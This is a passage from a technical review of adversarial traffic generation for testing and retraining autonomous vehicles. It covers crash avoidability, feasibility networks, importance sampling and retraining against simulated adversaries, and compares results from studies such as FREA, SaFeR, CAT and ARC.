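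Testers need to know whether a generated crash is avoidable because an unavoidable one usually reveals no fault in the software. They also need to know how likely it is, so that engineers can spend more time on the avoidable crashes that would happen often.

### When braking is enough

Suppose the adversarial vehicle cuts in while the vehicle under test is closing on it at 10 m/s. The vehicle under test takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road. If the adversary holds its speed, the vehicle under test needs a gap of

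$$d=v\,t_r+\frac{v^2}{2b}=10\times0.5+\frac{10^2}{2\times8}=5+6.25=11.25\text{ metres},$$

where $v$ is the closing speed, $t_r$ the reaction time and $b$ the braking. After a cut-in at 15 metres, it stops closing with 3.75 metres to spare. After a cut-in at 10 metres, it hits the adversary at about 4.5 m/s however well it brakes. Steering would not help either, because moving 2 metres sideways in the half-second that remains takes at least 16 m/s², far more than tyres can provide.

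Whether a crash is avoidable depends on the assumptions. If the adversary is travelling at 24 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s² as soon as it has merged, the vehicle under test needs a gap of 23.5 metres, so even the cut-in at 15 metres ends in a crash. If the adversary holds its speed and the vehicle under test reacts instantly, it needs only 6.25 metres and avoids a crash in the cut-in at 10 metres. In that cut-in it could also have started braking a second earlier, when the adversary began to drift towards its lane and the gap was still 20 metres. A claim that an adversary causes avoidable crashes therefore means little unless the researchers state the moment from which they judge avoidability and the braking and reaction time they assume for the vehicle under test.

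### Learning where an escape exists

Working out the required gap by hand is impractical at a junction with several moving cars. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, trained a neural network to estimate whether an escape exists and used it to restrain the adversary. They define a function $h(s)$ that is −1 while the vehicle under test keeps more than a set distance from other cars and a positive number $M$ when it comes closer. The value of a situation $s$ is then

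$$V^*(s)=\min_{\pi}\max_{t}\,h(s_t).$$

The maximum selects the worst moment of the drive that follows, and the minimum selects the driving policy that makes this moment least bad. Some policy keeps the car safe exactly when $V^*(s)\le0$, and the situations that meet this condition make up the **largest feasible region**. In the worked example, $V^*$ is −1 for a gap of 15 metres and $M$ for a gap of 10 metres.

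Running a single driving system in the simulator reveals only the ways to avoid a crash that this system finds. Chen and colleagues therefore collected safe and unsafe drives by several driving algorithms and trained the network on all of them.

The adversary learns with PPO, but which actions count as good depends on the network. If the vehicle under test has an escape both before and after a step, the adversary learns from its ordinary adversarial reward. Once the escape disappears, the adversary stops using that reward and learns only to restore the escape.

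Chen and colleagues tested this at junctions in two CARLA towns. The vehicle under test was Expert, a driving program from earlier research, used here as a surrogate. One of the baselines, KING, adjusts the paths of other cars by following a gradient. The infeasible ratio measures how often the vehicle under test was outside the estimated region.

| Adversary | Collisions, Town05 | Infeasible ratio, Town05 | Collisions, Town02 | Infeasible ratio, Town02 |
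|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| KING | 76.67% | 65.97% | – | – |
| PPO | 37.5% | 35.56% | 30.0% | 51.18% |
| PPO with a fixed penalty for leaving the region | 11.25% | 34.92% | 24.29% | 45.36% |
| FREA | 5.0% | 31.10% | 5.71% | 27.18% |

FREA still caused more near misses than ordinary simulated traffic, and its collisions were the least severe. It is less clear that FREA finds more useful failures than plain PPO. If only a third of plain PPO's collisions in Town05 were avoidable, 100 runs would still yield about 12 avoidable collisions, while FREA yields at most 5 collisions in total. Settling this would require checking whether the autonomous vehicle could have avoided each of plain PPO's crashes.

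The infeasible ratio is also puzzling. In Town05 it fell only from 35.56 to 31.10 per cent, while collisions fell by a factor of seven. If the vehicle under test had no escape in so many situations, it should have crashed in more than 5 per cent of runs. The discrepancy arises partly because the network counts coming too close as a failure even without contact. The network may also fail to recognise some escapes. Chen and colleagues report that the region changes with the training settings, which they attribute mainly to a shortage of data.

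FREA has no human driving prior, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their adversary tends to break traffic rules. The crashes it generates may therefore be avoidable but unlike those that human drivers cause.

### Picking the most dangerous of the likely movements

*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adds a model of human driving to the same idea. The model predicts movements the way a language model predicts words. Acceleration (from −5 to 5 m/s²) and turn rate (from −1.5 to 1.5 radians per second) are divided into 63 steps each, and the 3,969 combinations form a vocabulary of **motion tokens**. A transformer trained on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset gives every token a probability, based on the map and what all the cars have done so far.

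Twice a second, SaFeR chooses the adversary's next token in three steps:

1. It keeps the 20 most probable tokens and discards the rest.
2. For each of the 20, it calculates where the adversary would end up and asks a feasibility network like FREA's whether the vehicle under test would still have an escape.
3. Among the tokens that leave an escape, it takes the one that brings the two cars closest together. If none does, it takes the one with the lowest estimated value of $V^*$.

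The adversary needs no reinforcement learning because the search happens while it drives. Cui and colleagues did, however, simulate 300,000 interactions to train the feasibility network.

The researchers tested 1,000 scenes from the Waymo data and 1,000 from nuPlan, another collection of recorded driving, each in two phases. In the first, the vehicle under test replayed its recorded path without reacting, and the researchers counted collisions. In the second, a planner that could react drove the vehicle, and they measured the solution rate, which is how often it stayed safe. They also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the adversary's speeds with those of the recorded car. The table gives the results for the Waymo scenes.

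| Method | Collisions with the replayed vehicle | Solution rate | Speed divergence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ReGentS (follows gradients) | 73.3% | 51.0% | 0.259 |
| FREA | 53.6% | 71.9% | 0.213 |
| SAFE-SIM (diffusion model) | 61.6% | 54.9% | 0.197 |
| ADV-BMT (generates motion in reverse) | 91.5% | 32.4% | 0.251 |
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 |

On nuPlan, SaFeR collided with the replayed vehicle in 75.7 per cent of scenes and had a solution rate of 80.1 per cent, again the highest of the five.

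The best evidence for the feasibility check is that removing it lowered the solution rate from 86.5 to 52.7 per cent, while collisions with the replayed vehicle rose only from 76.1 to 82.7 per cent.

The solution rate is an imperfect measure of avoidability. A crash was avoidable if the planner escaped it, but a planner that crashes may have had no escape or may have driven badly, and bad driving is what a tester hopes to find. ADV-BMT's low solution rate therefore shows only that one planner failed to avoid most of the collisions ADV-BMT generated, although Cui and colleagues conclude from it that most are theoretically unavoidable. That planner also drove in a third of the interactions used to train SaFeR's feasibility network, which may favour SaFeR.

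The network probably also rules out some situations that have an escape. It ought to judge a situation by the best possible response. The recordings may not contain that response, so training settles on a skewed average of the recorded responses in which good outcomes pull four times as hard as bad ones. With Cui and colleagues' settings, a response that keeps the car safe has the value −1 and one that fails has the value 16. In a simplified case where a share $p$ of the responses succeed, the estimate $V$ satisfies

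$$0.8\,p\,(V+1)=0.2\,(1-p)\,(16-V).$$

$V$ reaches zero only at $p=0.8$, so the network would classify a situation as having no escape even if three-quarters of the recorded responses were successful. Discounting and the network's smoothing change the exact threshold, but the bias is towards caution. It keeps unavoidable crashes out of the test, but it also excludes hard situations that a good driver could survive, which are the most valuable ones.

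### Counting a crash at its true frequency

SaFeR's limit of 20 tokens keeps each movement plausible. With a limit of 10, collisions with the replayed vehicle fell to 20.3 per cent. With 50, they rose only to 79.4 per cent, while the speed divergence tripled. However, the limit selects tokens by rank and sets no minimum probability, so a sequence of permitted tokens can still be far less probable than the most likely sequence. If the adversary makes eight choices over four seconds, and each time picks a token one-fifth as probable as the most likely one, no single movement looks odd, but the whole sequence is only $0.2^8$, or about 2.6 millionths, as probable as the most likely sequence.

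**Importance sampling** lets a tester make a rare action more common and still estimate how often crashes would happen in real traffic, by counting each crash at a reduced weight. If people take action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability $p(a\mid s)$ and the adversary takes it with probability $q(a\mid s)$, the weight is $p/q$.

Suppose human drivers would cut in at a given moment with probability 0.001, and the adversary does so with probability 0.5. Each crash that follows a cut-in by the adversary then counts as $0.001/0.5=0.002$ of a crash. If 42 out of 100 tests end in such a crash, the estimated probability of this crash in ordinary traffic is $42\times0.002/100=0.00084$, or about 0.08 per cent. Calculating it directly gives the same result. The adversary cut in about 50 times and crashed 42 times, so 84 per cent of cut-ins lead to a crash, and 84 per cent of 0.001 is 0.00084.

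If a crash takes several unusual choices, their weights multiply:

$$\hat P(\text{crash})=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[\text{crash}_i]\prod_{k}\frac{p(a_k\mid s_k)}{q(a_k\mid s_k)}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of tests, and $\mathbb{1}[\text{crash}_i]$ is 1 if test $i$ ended in a crash and 0 otherwise. Two cut-ins like the one above would give a weight of 0.000004. The estimate also assumes that tests start from each situation as often as it occurs in traffic. If every test starts with the adversary in the perfect position for a cut-in, the 0.08 per cent applies only to encounters that begin that way and can't yet be read as a rate of crashes per mile.

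Hao and colleagues' collision rate of 42.17 per cent comes without such weights, so nobody can convert it into a rate for real traffic.

### Adjusting one car at a few moments

Importance sampling becomes unreliable if an adversary changes too many of its actions, because the weight of each test is then a product of hundreds of ratios. Most of these products are almost zero and a few are enormous, so the estimate depends on the few tests that happen to get large weights. The variance can grow exponentially with the number of altered actions.

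Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, leave the behaviour of almost all the traffic unchanged. Once a second, each background car chooses one of 33 actions: a lane change to either side or one of 31 accelerations. The probability of each action is its frequency in recordings of Michigan drivers, which contain about 14,000 highway lane changes. At each step, the program multiplies the human probability of every action by the chance that it would lead to a crash with a surrogate driver, modelled with IDM and MOBIL. This product, the **criticality**, is high only for dangerous actions that people actually take.

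The program alters at most one car at a time, the one with the highest total criticality. Its new probabilities are a mixture:

$$q(a\mid s)=\varepsilon\,p(a\mid s)+(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{\text{criticality}(a\mid s)}{\text{total criticality}(s)}.$$

If the cut-in is the only dangerous action and $\varepsilon=0.5$, its probability rises from 0.001 to about 0.5, as in the example above. The first term ensures that the car can still do anything a person might do. The test therefore omits no human action that could cause a crash, which makes the estimate unbiased, meaning correct on average.

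Feng and colleagues tested two simulated autonomous vehicles on 400-metre stretches, one using IDM and MOBIL and the other trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows how many tests each needed before the estimated crash rate reached a fixed precision.

| Vehicle under test | Ordinary traffic | Adjusted traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IDM and MOBIL | 43.9 million | 87,400 | about 500 times |
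| Reinforcement learning | 141 million | 23,200 | about 6,000 times |

The program altered only 1.7 and 1.5 per cent of the actions of nearby cars. The size of the speed-up is uncertain. When the researchers averaged ten repetitions with different values of $\varepsilon$, it ranged from about 240 to 390 times for the first vehicle and from 15,000 to 62,000 times for the second.

The second vehicle crashed in 4.6 per cent of the adjusted tests, but in ordinary simulated traffic it crashed only about once in 6 million tests, or once in 1.54 million miles. Its unweighted crash rate was therefore also misleading, at nearly 300,000 times the rate in ordinary traffic.

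The weighted rate includes any crashes that the vehicle under test could not have avoided. To count only the avoidable ones, a tester could add up the weights of the crashes that began inside the feasible region. If the region is accurate, combining the two methods in this way would show both whether a crash was avoidable and how likely it was, using one set of tests.

In a later study, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained neural networks to decide which adversarial manoeuvre a background car should make. Because useful training data is rare, their method removes the uneventful situations from each drive and connects the critical ones directly. According to Michigan Engineering (2023), this produces more rare events in less time, which makes testing much cheaper. They report evaluation between 1,000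 and 100,000 times as fast as in ordinary traffic, again without bias.

### Can a GAIL policy supply the human probabilities?

The weight $p/q$ depends on two models, and errors in them have different effects. If the adversary's probabilities $q$ rest on a poor surrogate, the test wastes time on harmless manoeuvres, but the weights correct for this. If the human probabilities $p$ are wrong, the estimated crash rate is wrong too, and more tests won't correct it. If the true human probability were 0.001 and the model gave 0.0001, the 0.08 per cent in the example would become 0.008 per cent.

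A GAIL policy trained on ordinary traffic outputs a probability for every action, so it could in principle provide $p$. But GAIL's training objective barely changes when the policy gets rare actions wrong. Suppose people cut in with probability 0.001 and the policy never does. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two is then 0.00035, about 0.05 per cent of its maximum. The policy can therefore lose the cut-in through mode collapse with almost no effect on its training score, and every crash caused by a cut-in would then have a weight of zero.

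A second problem is that the policy's bell-shaped output can give rare actions the wrong probability. The bell curve $N(0,1)$ from the earlier braking examples gives braking harder than 4 m/s² a probability of about 1 in 30,000. If people in the same situation brake that hard once in 1,000 decisions, the model underestimates the probability by a factor of about 30, however well it fits their usual braking. Kuefler and colleagues' highway policy had this kind of fault, since it braked hard too rarely.

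Small errors in probability also compound, because these policies act ten times a second and a cut-in takes many actions. If the policy overestimates the probability of each of 30 actions by 10 per cent, it overestimates the probability of the whole manoeuvre by a factor of $1.1^{30}\approx17$. Feng and colleagues reduce this problem by treating a lane change as a single choice.

Counting frequencies, as the study does, also has limits. If the recordings contain 10,000 decisions in similar situations and 0.1 per cent of them are cut-ins, the estimate is based on about 10 examples and has a typical error of around 30 per cent. In 2,000 kilometres of the study's simulated ordinary traffic, no car ever cut in less than 1.5 seconds ahead of the vehicle under test. Real drivers surely do so more often. At the reported traffic volume, cars in a lane pass about 2.6 seconds apart, so a driver who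 merges into the middle of an average gap leaves roughly 1.3 seconds. The speed-up is measured against this simulated traffic, so it doesn't show whether that traffic is realistic.

A model trained by behavioural cloning may provide better probabilities than GAIL even if it drives worse, because cloning's logarithmic objective penalises a model infinitely if it gives any recorded action a probability of zero. Models that predict motion tokens are normally trained in the same way, and they aren't restricted to a bell curve. To check any of these models, researchers could take recordings not used in training, find the possible actions at each moment that the model gives a probability near 0.001, and see whether drivers took about one in a thousand of them. None of the GAIL driving experiments described so far includes this test.

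GAIL can still help choose the adversary's actions. An adversary trained with GAIL and PPO could provide $q$, which must be known but need not be realistic, while $p$ comes from counted frequencies or a tested model. The adversary would have to mix in ordinary human actions, as Feng and colleagues' adversary does, so that it gives every action a person might take a nonzero probability.

### What the newer generators need

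SaFeR needs a large collection of recordings, but it can attack a new vehicle without retraining. A GAIL adversary learns from smaller datasets but needs long training in a simulator. SaFeR's model also gives explicit probabilities, although SaFeR always takes the most dangerous permitted token, so every other token has zero probability of being chosen. Importance sampling would therefore work only if SaFeR chose tokens at random.

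**Diffusion models** learn to turn random noise into realistic data by training on real examples with added noise. A diffusion-based traffic model starts from a noisy path and removes the noise step by step. To make the path adversarial, researchers nudge it towards the vehicle under test at each step. *CrashDiffuser* and SAFE-SIM both use this approach, and SAFE-SIM had the second-lowest speed divergence in Cui and colleagues' comparison. Unlike a single bell curve, a diffusion model can represent several quite different manoeuvres in the same situation. But generating a path takes many passes through the network, and calculating its exact probability takes a lot of computation, which makes importance sampling harder.

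These models differ little in how realistically they simulate ordinary driving. Cui and colleagues scored several of them on the realism scale of the Waymo simulation challenge. On the Waymo scenes, a diffusion model scored 0.764 and their own token model scored 0.773.

An attacker who can see inside the victim's software can also use the method in *SAGA* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which starts from a harmless traffic scene and adjusts the other cars' acceleration and steering until the victim crashes. A simple mathematical model of a car converts these controls into movement, a rendering step converts the movement into what the victim observes, and the victim's network converts those observations into driving commands. Every step is differentiable, so the program can calculate how a slight change in another car's steering would alter the victim's response. Trial-and-error search requires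 running the scene repeatedly to find this out. Wang and colleagues found that existing search methods took more than 150 rounds on average and succeeded in only 45 per cent of cases.

SAGA's reported success rate is 25 per cent higher than that of trial-and-error search, but only 2 per cent higher than that of KING, which already used gradients. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from access to the victim, which commercial driving systems rarely offer, rather than from SAGA's own design. SAGA does not imitate drivers, so its realism comes from physical limits and traffic rules. Its definition of an extreme scenario includes a collision that is "unavoidable" for the victim's current policy, which is a much weaker condition than being unavoidable under any policy.

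Language models can also generate the adversary. In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) give a language model 27 traffic regulations, 100 driving-test questions and 14 types of situation that commonly precede crashes. The model proposes a threat, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck, and writes it as code for CARLA. A second program then moves background cars to block the tested vehicle's view or escape route. These cars follow fixed paths, so unlike a GAIL adversary they cannot adapt if the tested vehicle brakes early.

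This method, ScenGE, caused collisions in 82.0 per cent of scenarios, averaged over three simulated vehicles. The paper's reported improvement of 31.96 per cent is the difference in percentage points between this result and the average of five older methods, four of which scored below 50 per cent. The improvement over the best of them, which scored 75.1 per cent, is 6.9 points.

| Method | What makes it realistic | Main preparation | What it needs from the vehicle under test |
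|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL with an adversarial reward | Imitation of recorded drivers | Long training in a simulator | Positions and speeds, over many simulated runs |
| SaFeR | Choice among likely recorded movements | Large driving dataset and 300,000 simulated interactions | Positions and speeds |
| Diffusion model with guidance | Paths learned from recordings | Large driving dataset | Position or predicted path |
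| SAGA | Physical limits and traffic rules | A simulator that allows gradients | The inside of its neural network |
| ScenGE | Rules and known types of crash | Language model and background knowledge | Usually a recorded path to plan around |

None of these studies compares its method with GAIL on the same task. Chen and colleagues cite Hao and colleagues' work but do not test the adversary from it. Cui and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues do not include GAIL among their baselines. Results also cannot be compared reliably across papers. FREA's collision rate is 5 per cent in its own paper and 53.6 per cent in Cui and colleagues' table, a difference due mostly to the vehicle in the second test being unable to react. Zhou and colleagues list the lack of standard measures as one of the field's persistent gaps.

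A fair comparison would test a GAIL adversary and competing methods with the same recordings, starting situations and vehicle under test. It would report the share of avoidable crashes and their weighted frequency, using a human driver model that none of the methods had trained on. Until someone does this, the claim that newer generators have overtaken GAIL rests on their better models of ordinary traffic rather than on better attacks. Those models may still do poorly on rare events such as crashes, since Song and colleagues identify poor performance on underrepresented data as a common weakness of generative AI in this field in their survey.

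### From the surrogate driver to the full system

Researchers who train an adversary against a surrogate hope that its attacks will also work on the real software. Chen and colleagues provide a small test of this. They trained adversaries against each of two simulated drivers, Expert and PlanT, and tested every adversary on both. PlanT is a learned planner that works from a list of objects instead of camera images.

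| Adversary | Trained against | Expert crashes, Town05 | PlanT crashes, Town05 | Expert crashes, Town02 | PlanT crashes, Town02 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO | Expert | 36% | 61% | 40% | 70% |
| PPO | PlanT | 26% | 45% | 21% | 51% |
| FREA | Expert | 4% | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| FREA | PlanT | 5% | 9% | 14% | 17% |

PlanT crashed more often than Expert in every comparison, but both drivers' crash rates depended on which of them the adversary had trained against. Surprisingly, PPO adversaries trained against Expert were more dangerous to PlanT than those trained against PlanT itself. An attack trained on a surrogate can therefore work better on another driver than on the surrogate, but its crash rate on the surrogate is a poor guide to its crash rate on other drivers.

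FREA's results, which Chen and colleagues describe as remarkably stable, vary little in percentage points, partly because the crash rates are low. In Town02, changing the training driver raised PlanT's crash rate from 10 to 17 per cent, a larger relative change than PPO's. Each figure is an average of only ten runs.

How much a mismatch matters depends on the purpose of the test. In Feng and colleagues' method, a poor surrogate slows the estimate without making it wrong, though the speed-up can disappear entirely. If the real software has a weakness that the surrogate lacks, the program does not classify the manoeuvre that exposes it as dangerous, and so does not make that manoeuvre more frequent. Finding the failure would then take about as long as in ordinary traffic. This problem is serious with IDM and MOBIL, which are designed not to collide and never misread a camera image. For a tester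 who wants a list of failures to fix, a crash that happens only to the surrogate is useless.

Some evidence comes from complete driving systems. In the 2023 study, Feng and colleagues tested a real car running Autoware on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to surround it with simulated traffic. Liu and colleagues report that their scenarios also challenge LMDrive, a driving system built on a large vision-language model, and that tests with real vehicles support the scenarios' plausibility. These experiments show that generated traffic can challenge a full system, but they don't measure what share of the crashes found on a surrogate would happen again with the full system.

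Researchers could measure that share fairly simply by taking 100 avoidable crashes that an adversary caused when IDM controlled the tested vehicle, starting the full system from the same positions, and letting the adversary react as before. They would also need to run the full system without the adversarial reward, since a system with a slow camera might crash in some of those situations anyway. If 60 crashes recurred with the adversary and 5 without it, IDM would be a useful surrogate for the full system. If only 10 recurred, the adversary would mostly have learned to exploit behaviour specific to IDM.

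## Training autonomous vehicles against adversarial drivers

Engineers can use a list of avoidable crashes to find where a driving system fails. If the system learns from experience, they can also train it further against the adversary in the simulator. Some vehicles crash less often after this training, but in one experiment the vehicle learned to stay nearly 600 metres behind the car in front.

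### The retraining loop

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the vehicle under test, so that its policy stops changing.
2. Train the adversarial vehicle against it.
3. Collect the encounters in which the vehicle under test fails.
4. Unfreeze the vehicle and continue its training on those encounters, preferably mixed with ordinary traffic.
5. Test it against the old adversary and in ordinary traffic.

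The last step needs both tests because the same network handles emergencies and everyday driving. An update that makes the vehicle brake for a car drifting into its lane may also make it brake for a car that is only close to the lane marking. Researchers can then repeat the loop with a new adversary to look for remaining weaknesses.

Many studies merge steps 3 and 4 by leaving the trained adversary in the simulator during retraining. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, trains a vehicle with PPO among cars that follow IDM, trains adversaries against it, and then uses PPO again to train a vehicle among those adversaries.

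In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, Sharif and Marijan (2021) tested adversarial retraining on two cars at a T-junction in CARLA. Each car had a PPO policy that received small camera images. The researchers first trained the cars without an adversary, then froze their policies and trained two adversaries separately. One adversary was rewarded for collisions and for leaving its lane, the other only for leaving its lane. Neither had a human driving prior. The researchers then retrained both cars against each adversary. The table gives the rate of collisions with other cars within an episode, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over 50 episodes.

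| Adversary present | First car, before | First car, after | Second car, before | Second car, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Seeks collisions | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Leaves its lane | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.07 |

Retraining against the collision-seeking adversary made both cars perform worse. Sharif and Marijan attribute this to the adversary's deliberate collisions, from which the cars could rarely recover, whereas the other adversary kept enough distance for the cars to learn to avoid it. Unstable training may also have contributed, since the collision-seeking adversary's reward fluctuated throughout its training.

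The original cars never hit each other without an adversary. Sharif and Marijan tested the retrained cars only with an adversary, so nobody knows whether they still drove as well without one.

### When both sides learn at once

Researchers can also skip the freezing and update both policies in the same simulation. The aim is then

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\alpha}\;J(\pi,\alpha),$$

where $J$ is the expected return of the vehicle under test when it drives with policy $\pi$ against an adversary with policy $\alpha$. The best $\pi$ is the one that does least badly against its worst opponent.

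Training is harder when the vehicle and the adversary learn together, because each side's opponent keeps changing. If the vehicle's policy is fixed, a cut-in that worked in one round of training will work in the next. If the vehicle is also learning, the adversary's estimate of what works is based partly on the vehicle's earlier policies, and the vehicle has the same problem with the adversary.

Training the adversary and the vehicle under test simultaneously means the vehicle doesn't keep practising against an attack it has already mastered, but the two can also cycle through the same strategies. Suppose the adversary learns to brake suddenly, so the vehicle leaves a larger gap. The adversary then starts cutting into the gap, the vehicle closes it, and sudden braking works again. Each change improves performance against the current opponent, yet the vehicle returns to its original behaviour.

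Gupta, Coleman and Siegel (2020), in *Towards Safer Self-Driving Through Great PAIN (Physically Adversarial Intelligent Networks)*, trained both the vehicle under test and its adversary in CARLA. The vehicle had to complete a 1.4-kilometre route. The adversary started ahead of it, facing it, and was rewarded for hitting it. The adversary had no human driving prior. With a simpler reward, it learned to drive in circles and block the road, so the researchers added reward terms for following a route and steering less.

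They compared the original vehicle with versions from two stages of the joint training, using 100 runs for each test.

| | Original | After 243,000 episodes | After 353,000 episodes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Completed 95% of the route among 50 moving cars | 23% | 49% | 61% |
| Completed 95% of the route with five stationary cars in the way | 4% | 12% | 22% |
| Hit by the adversary | 22% | 34% | 28% |

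All three versions completed the route every time on an empty road. The improvement among other cars is large, though the original vehicle had trained without any other cars. Training with one ordinary car might have helped almost as much, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this.

The adversary hit the retrained versions more often than the original. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the adversary's training against those versions, and argue that ordinary driving matters more because most real collisions are accidental. With 100 runs per version, the difference between 22 and 28 per cent could also be due to chance.

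### Learning one adversary's habits

A vehicle trained against a single adversary may learn to beat only that adversary. For example, even after the humanoid runner described earlier was retrained, a new blocker could still beat it.

*ARC* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2021) tests a vehicle that follows an adversarial vehicle on a highway and controls only its own speed. The tested vehicle began as a behavioural clone of a simulator's default driver, which keeps a headway of 2 seconds (the time it would take to cover the gap). The adversary earns more reward the shorter the headway becomes. It has no human driving prior, but it cannot brake harder than 6 m/s² or drive slower than 12 m/s.

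These limits are meant to keep every collision avoidable, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s on a slippery road where the vehicle under test can brake at only 3.9 m/s². If it reacts in half a second, it needs a gap of about 23 metres. A 2-second headway gives it 60 metres.

During retraining, the vehicle minimises

$$\mathcal L=-\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda\,\lvert a-a_{\text{old}}\rvert.$$

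The first term rewards the vehicle for increasing the adversary's loss. The second, called **distillation**, penalises any difference between the vehicle's action $a$ and the action $a_{\text{old}}$ that the original clone would have taken. Kuutti and colleagues then trained new adversaries against each retrained vehicle for 2,500 episodes and counted the collisions.

| Retraining | Average headway, ordinary driving | Collisions, ordinary driving | Collisions with new adversaries |
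|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 2.0 s | 0 | 800 |
| One fixed adversary, no distillation | 21.1 s | 0 | 0 |
| One fixed adversary | 3.3 s | 55 | 2,490 |
| One learning adversary | 2.0 s | 0 | 1,150 |
| 5 learning adversaries | 2.0 s | 0 | 456 |
| 25 learning adversaries | 2.0 s | 0 | 78 |
| 50 learning adversaries | 2.0 s | 0 | 320 |

With distillation, training against one fixed adversary was worse than no adversarial training. The vehicle crashed in almost every episode with a new adversary and began to crash in ordinary driving. Training against 25 adversaries that kept learning cut collisions by 90 per cent. Training against 50 was less effective, possibly because the total amount of training stayed the same, so each adversary got too little.

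Training against many adversaries therefore addresses the objection well, at least for adversaries of the same type. The new adversaries had the same reward and could still only accelerate and brake in front of the vehicle. Kuutti and colleagues did not test whether the vehicle would handle cut-ins better.

More varied attacks might help with that. Liu and colleagues, whose ScenGE method uses a language model to invent threats, trained a vehicle on eight types of scenario and tested it on unseen routes. It crashed in 3.1 per cent of tests, compared with 4.3 to 21.6 per cent for vehicles trained on scenarios from five older methods. The paper describes the 3.1 per cent as a reduction, but its table shows that this is the crash rate after training. The paper does not give the rate before training, so the size of the improvement is unknown. ScenGE's adversaries have no human driving prior either.

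### Driving too cautiously

Tests of a retrained vehicle have to measure its progress as well as its crashes. In the ARC experiment, the vehicle with the best collision record had a headway of 21 seconds. It never crashed, because no adversary could get it to come close. But a lane of these vehicles would carry only about 170 cars an hour, compared with 1,800 at a headway of 2 seconds.

Excessive caution can be the correct response to the training traffic. Suppose a completed trip at normal speed earns a reward of 10, a crash earns −10, and crawling is always safe but earns only 2. If the adversary causes a crash on half of all trips at normal speed, driving normally earns 0 on average and the vehicle should crawl. If it causes a crash on one trip in ten, driving normally earns 8 on average. Adversarial training makes attacks far more common than they are on real roads, so mixing in plenty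 of ordinary traffic is an obvious remedy. Distillation is another, although it also preserves the original policy's faults.

Making the attacks more humanlike could help too. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, used a human driving prior, though not one trained with GAIL. Their prior is a forecasting network trained on recorded traffic, which proposes 32 possible paths for the adversarial vehicle and gives each a probability. CAT compares these paths with the last five drives of the vehicle under test in the same scene. It selects the path $i$ with the highest score

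$$p_i\sum_j q_j\,c_{ij},$$

where $p_i$ is the path's probability, $q_j$ is the probability of drive $j$ under the vehicle's policy at the time, and $c_{ij}$ is 0 if the two would not collide and up to 1 if they would. Suppose the five drives are equally likely, and ignore the timing of collisions. A path with a probability of 0.3 that hits one of them scores 0.06, while a path with a probability of 0.05 that hits all five scores 0.05, so CAT prefers the more natural attack. But if only an improbable path leads to a collision, CAT will choose it.

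CAT chooses a new path for the adversary as the vehicle improves, so its attacks keep up with the training. Within an episode, however, the adversary follows its path without reacting to the vehicle. The researchers trained vehicles on 400 scenes from the Waymo dataset and tested them on another 100.

| Training traffic | Route completed, recorded traffic | Crashes, recorded traffic | Crashes, CAT's attacks |
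|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recorded traffic only | 72.9% | 19.9% | 43.3% |
| Rule-based attacks | 62.4% | 15.6% | 30.3% |
| Attacks from the forecaster, prepared in advance | 68.9% | 17.2% | 37.0% |
| CAT | 72.5% | 13.4% | 28.2% |

Training against the rule-based attacks reduced crashes but also lowered the vehicle's route completion by 10 percentage points, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to excessive caution. CAT reduced crashes further with almost no loss of route completion.

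This is the closest evidence that a human driving prior limits over-caution, but CAT also adapts its attacks to the vehicle, which could explain part of the difference. Attacks from the same forecaster without this adaptation still gave better route completion than the rule-based ones, which suggests that the prior matters too. In the last column, CAT's vehicle has an advantage because it had practised against the same kind of attack.

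### Crashes that teach nothing

If a crash is unavoidable, braking and steering lead to the same penalty, so PPO cannot learn from the penalty which action is better. The vehicle can improve its return only by staying out of such situations, for instance by never driving beside another car. Unavoidable crashes could therefore also make it too cautious.

One response to unsolvable scenes is to remove them from the training. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) started with the same type of forecaster as CAT and let a rule-based expert drive the vehicle under test in the generated scenes. They then adjusted the forecaster to favour dangerous paths that the expert could survive. The share of scenes that they classify as unsolvable fell from about 4 to 0.1 per cent. The average shortest time to collision stayed at 0.58 seconds, so the scenes remained dangerous.

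They also trained a network to predict how likely the vehicle was to succeed in each scene at its current skill. They then selected training scenes in proportion to the predicted chance of failure, so a scene with a 20 per cent chance of success came up eight times as often as one with a 90 per cent chance. An unsolvable scene would always keep the highest priority, so this method works only if such scenes are rare.

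The table gives the results on 98 unseen Waymo scenes, with standard deviations for the crash rates.

| Training | Crashes, recorded traffic | Route completed, recorded traffic | Crashes, adversarial traffic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7 ± 2.7% | 73.7% | 40.3 ± 1.5% |
| CAT | 16.0 ± 1.3% | 75.7% | 35.8 ± 2.0% |
| Solvable attacks | 14.8 ± 2.6% | 77.8% | 33.3 ± 1.3% |
| Solvable attacks, selected by difficulty | 11.8 ± 1.8% | 79.3% | 31.4 ± 3.5% |

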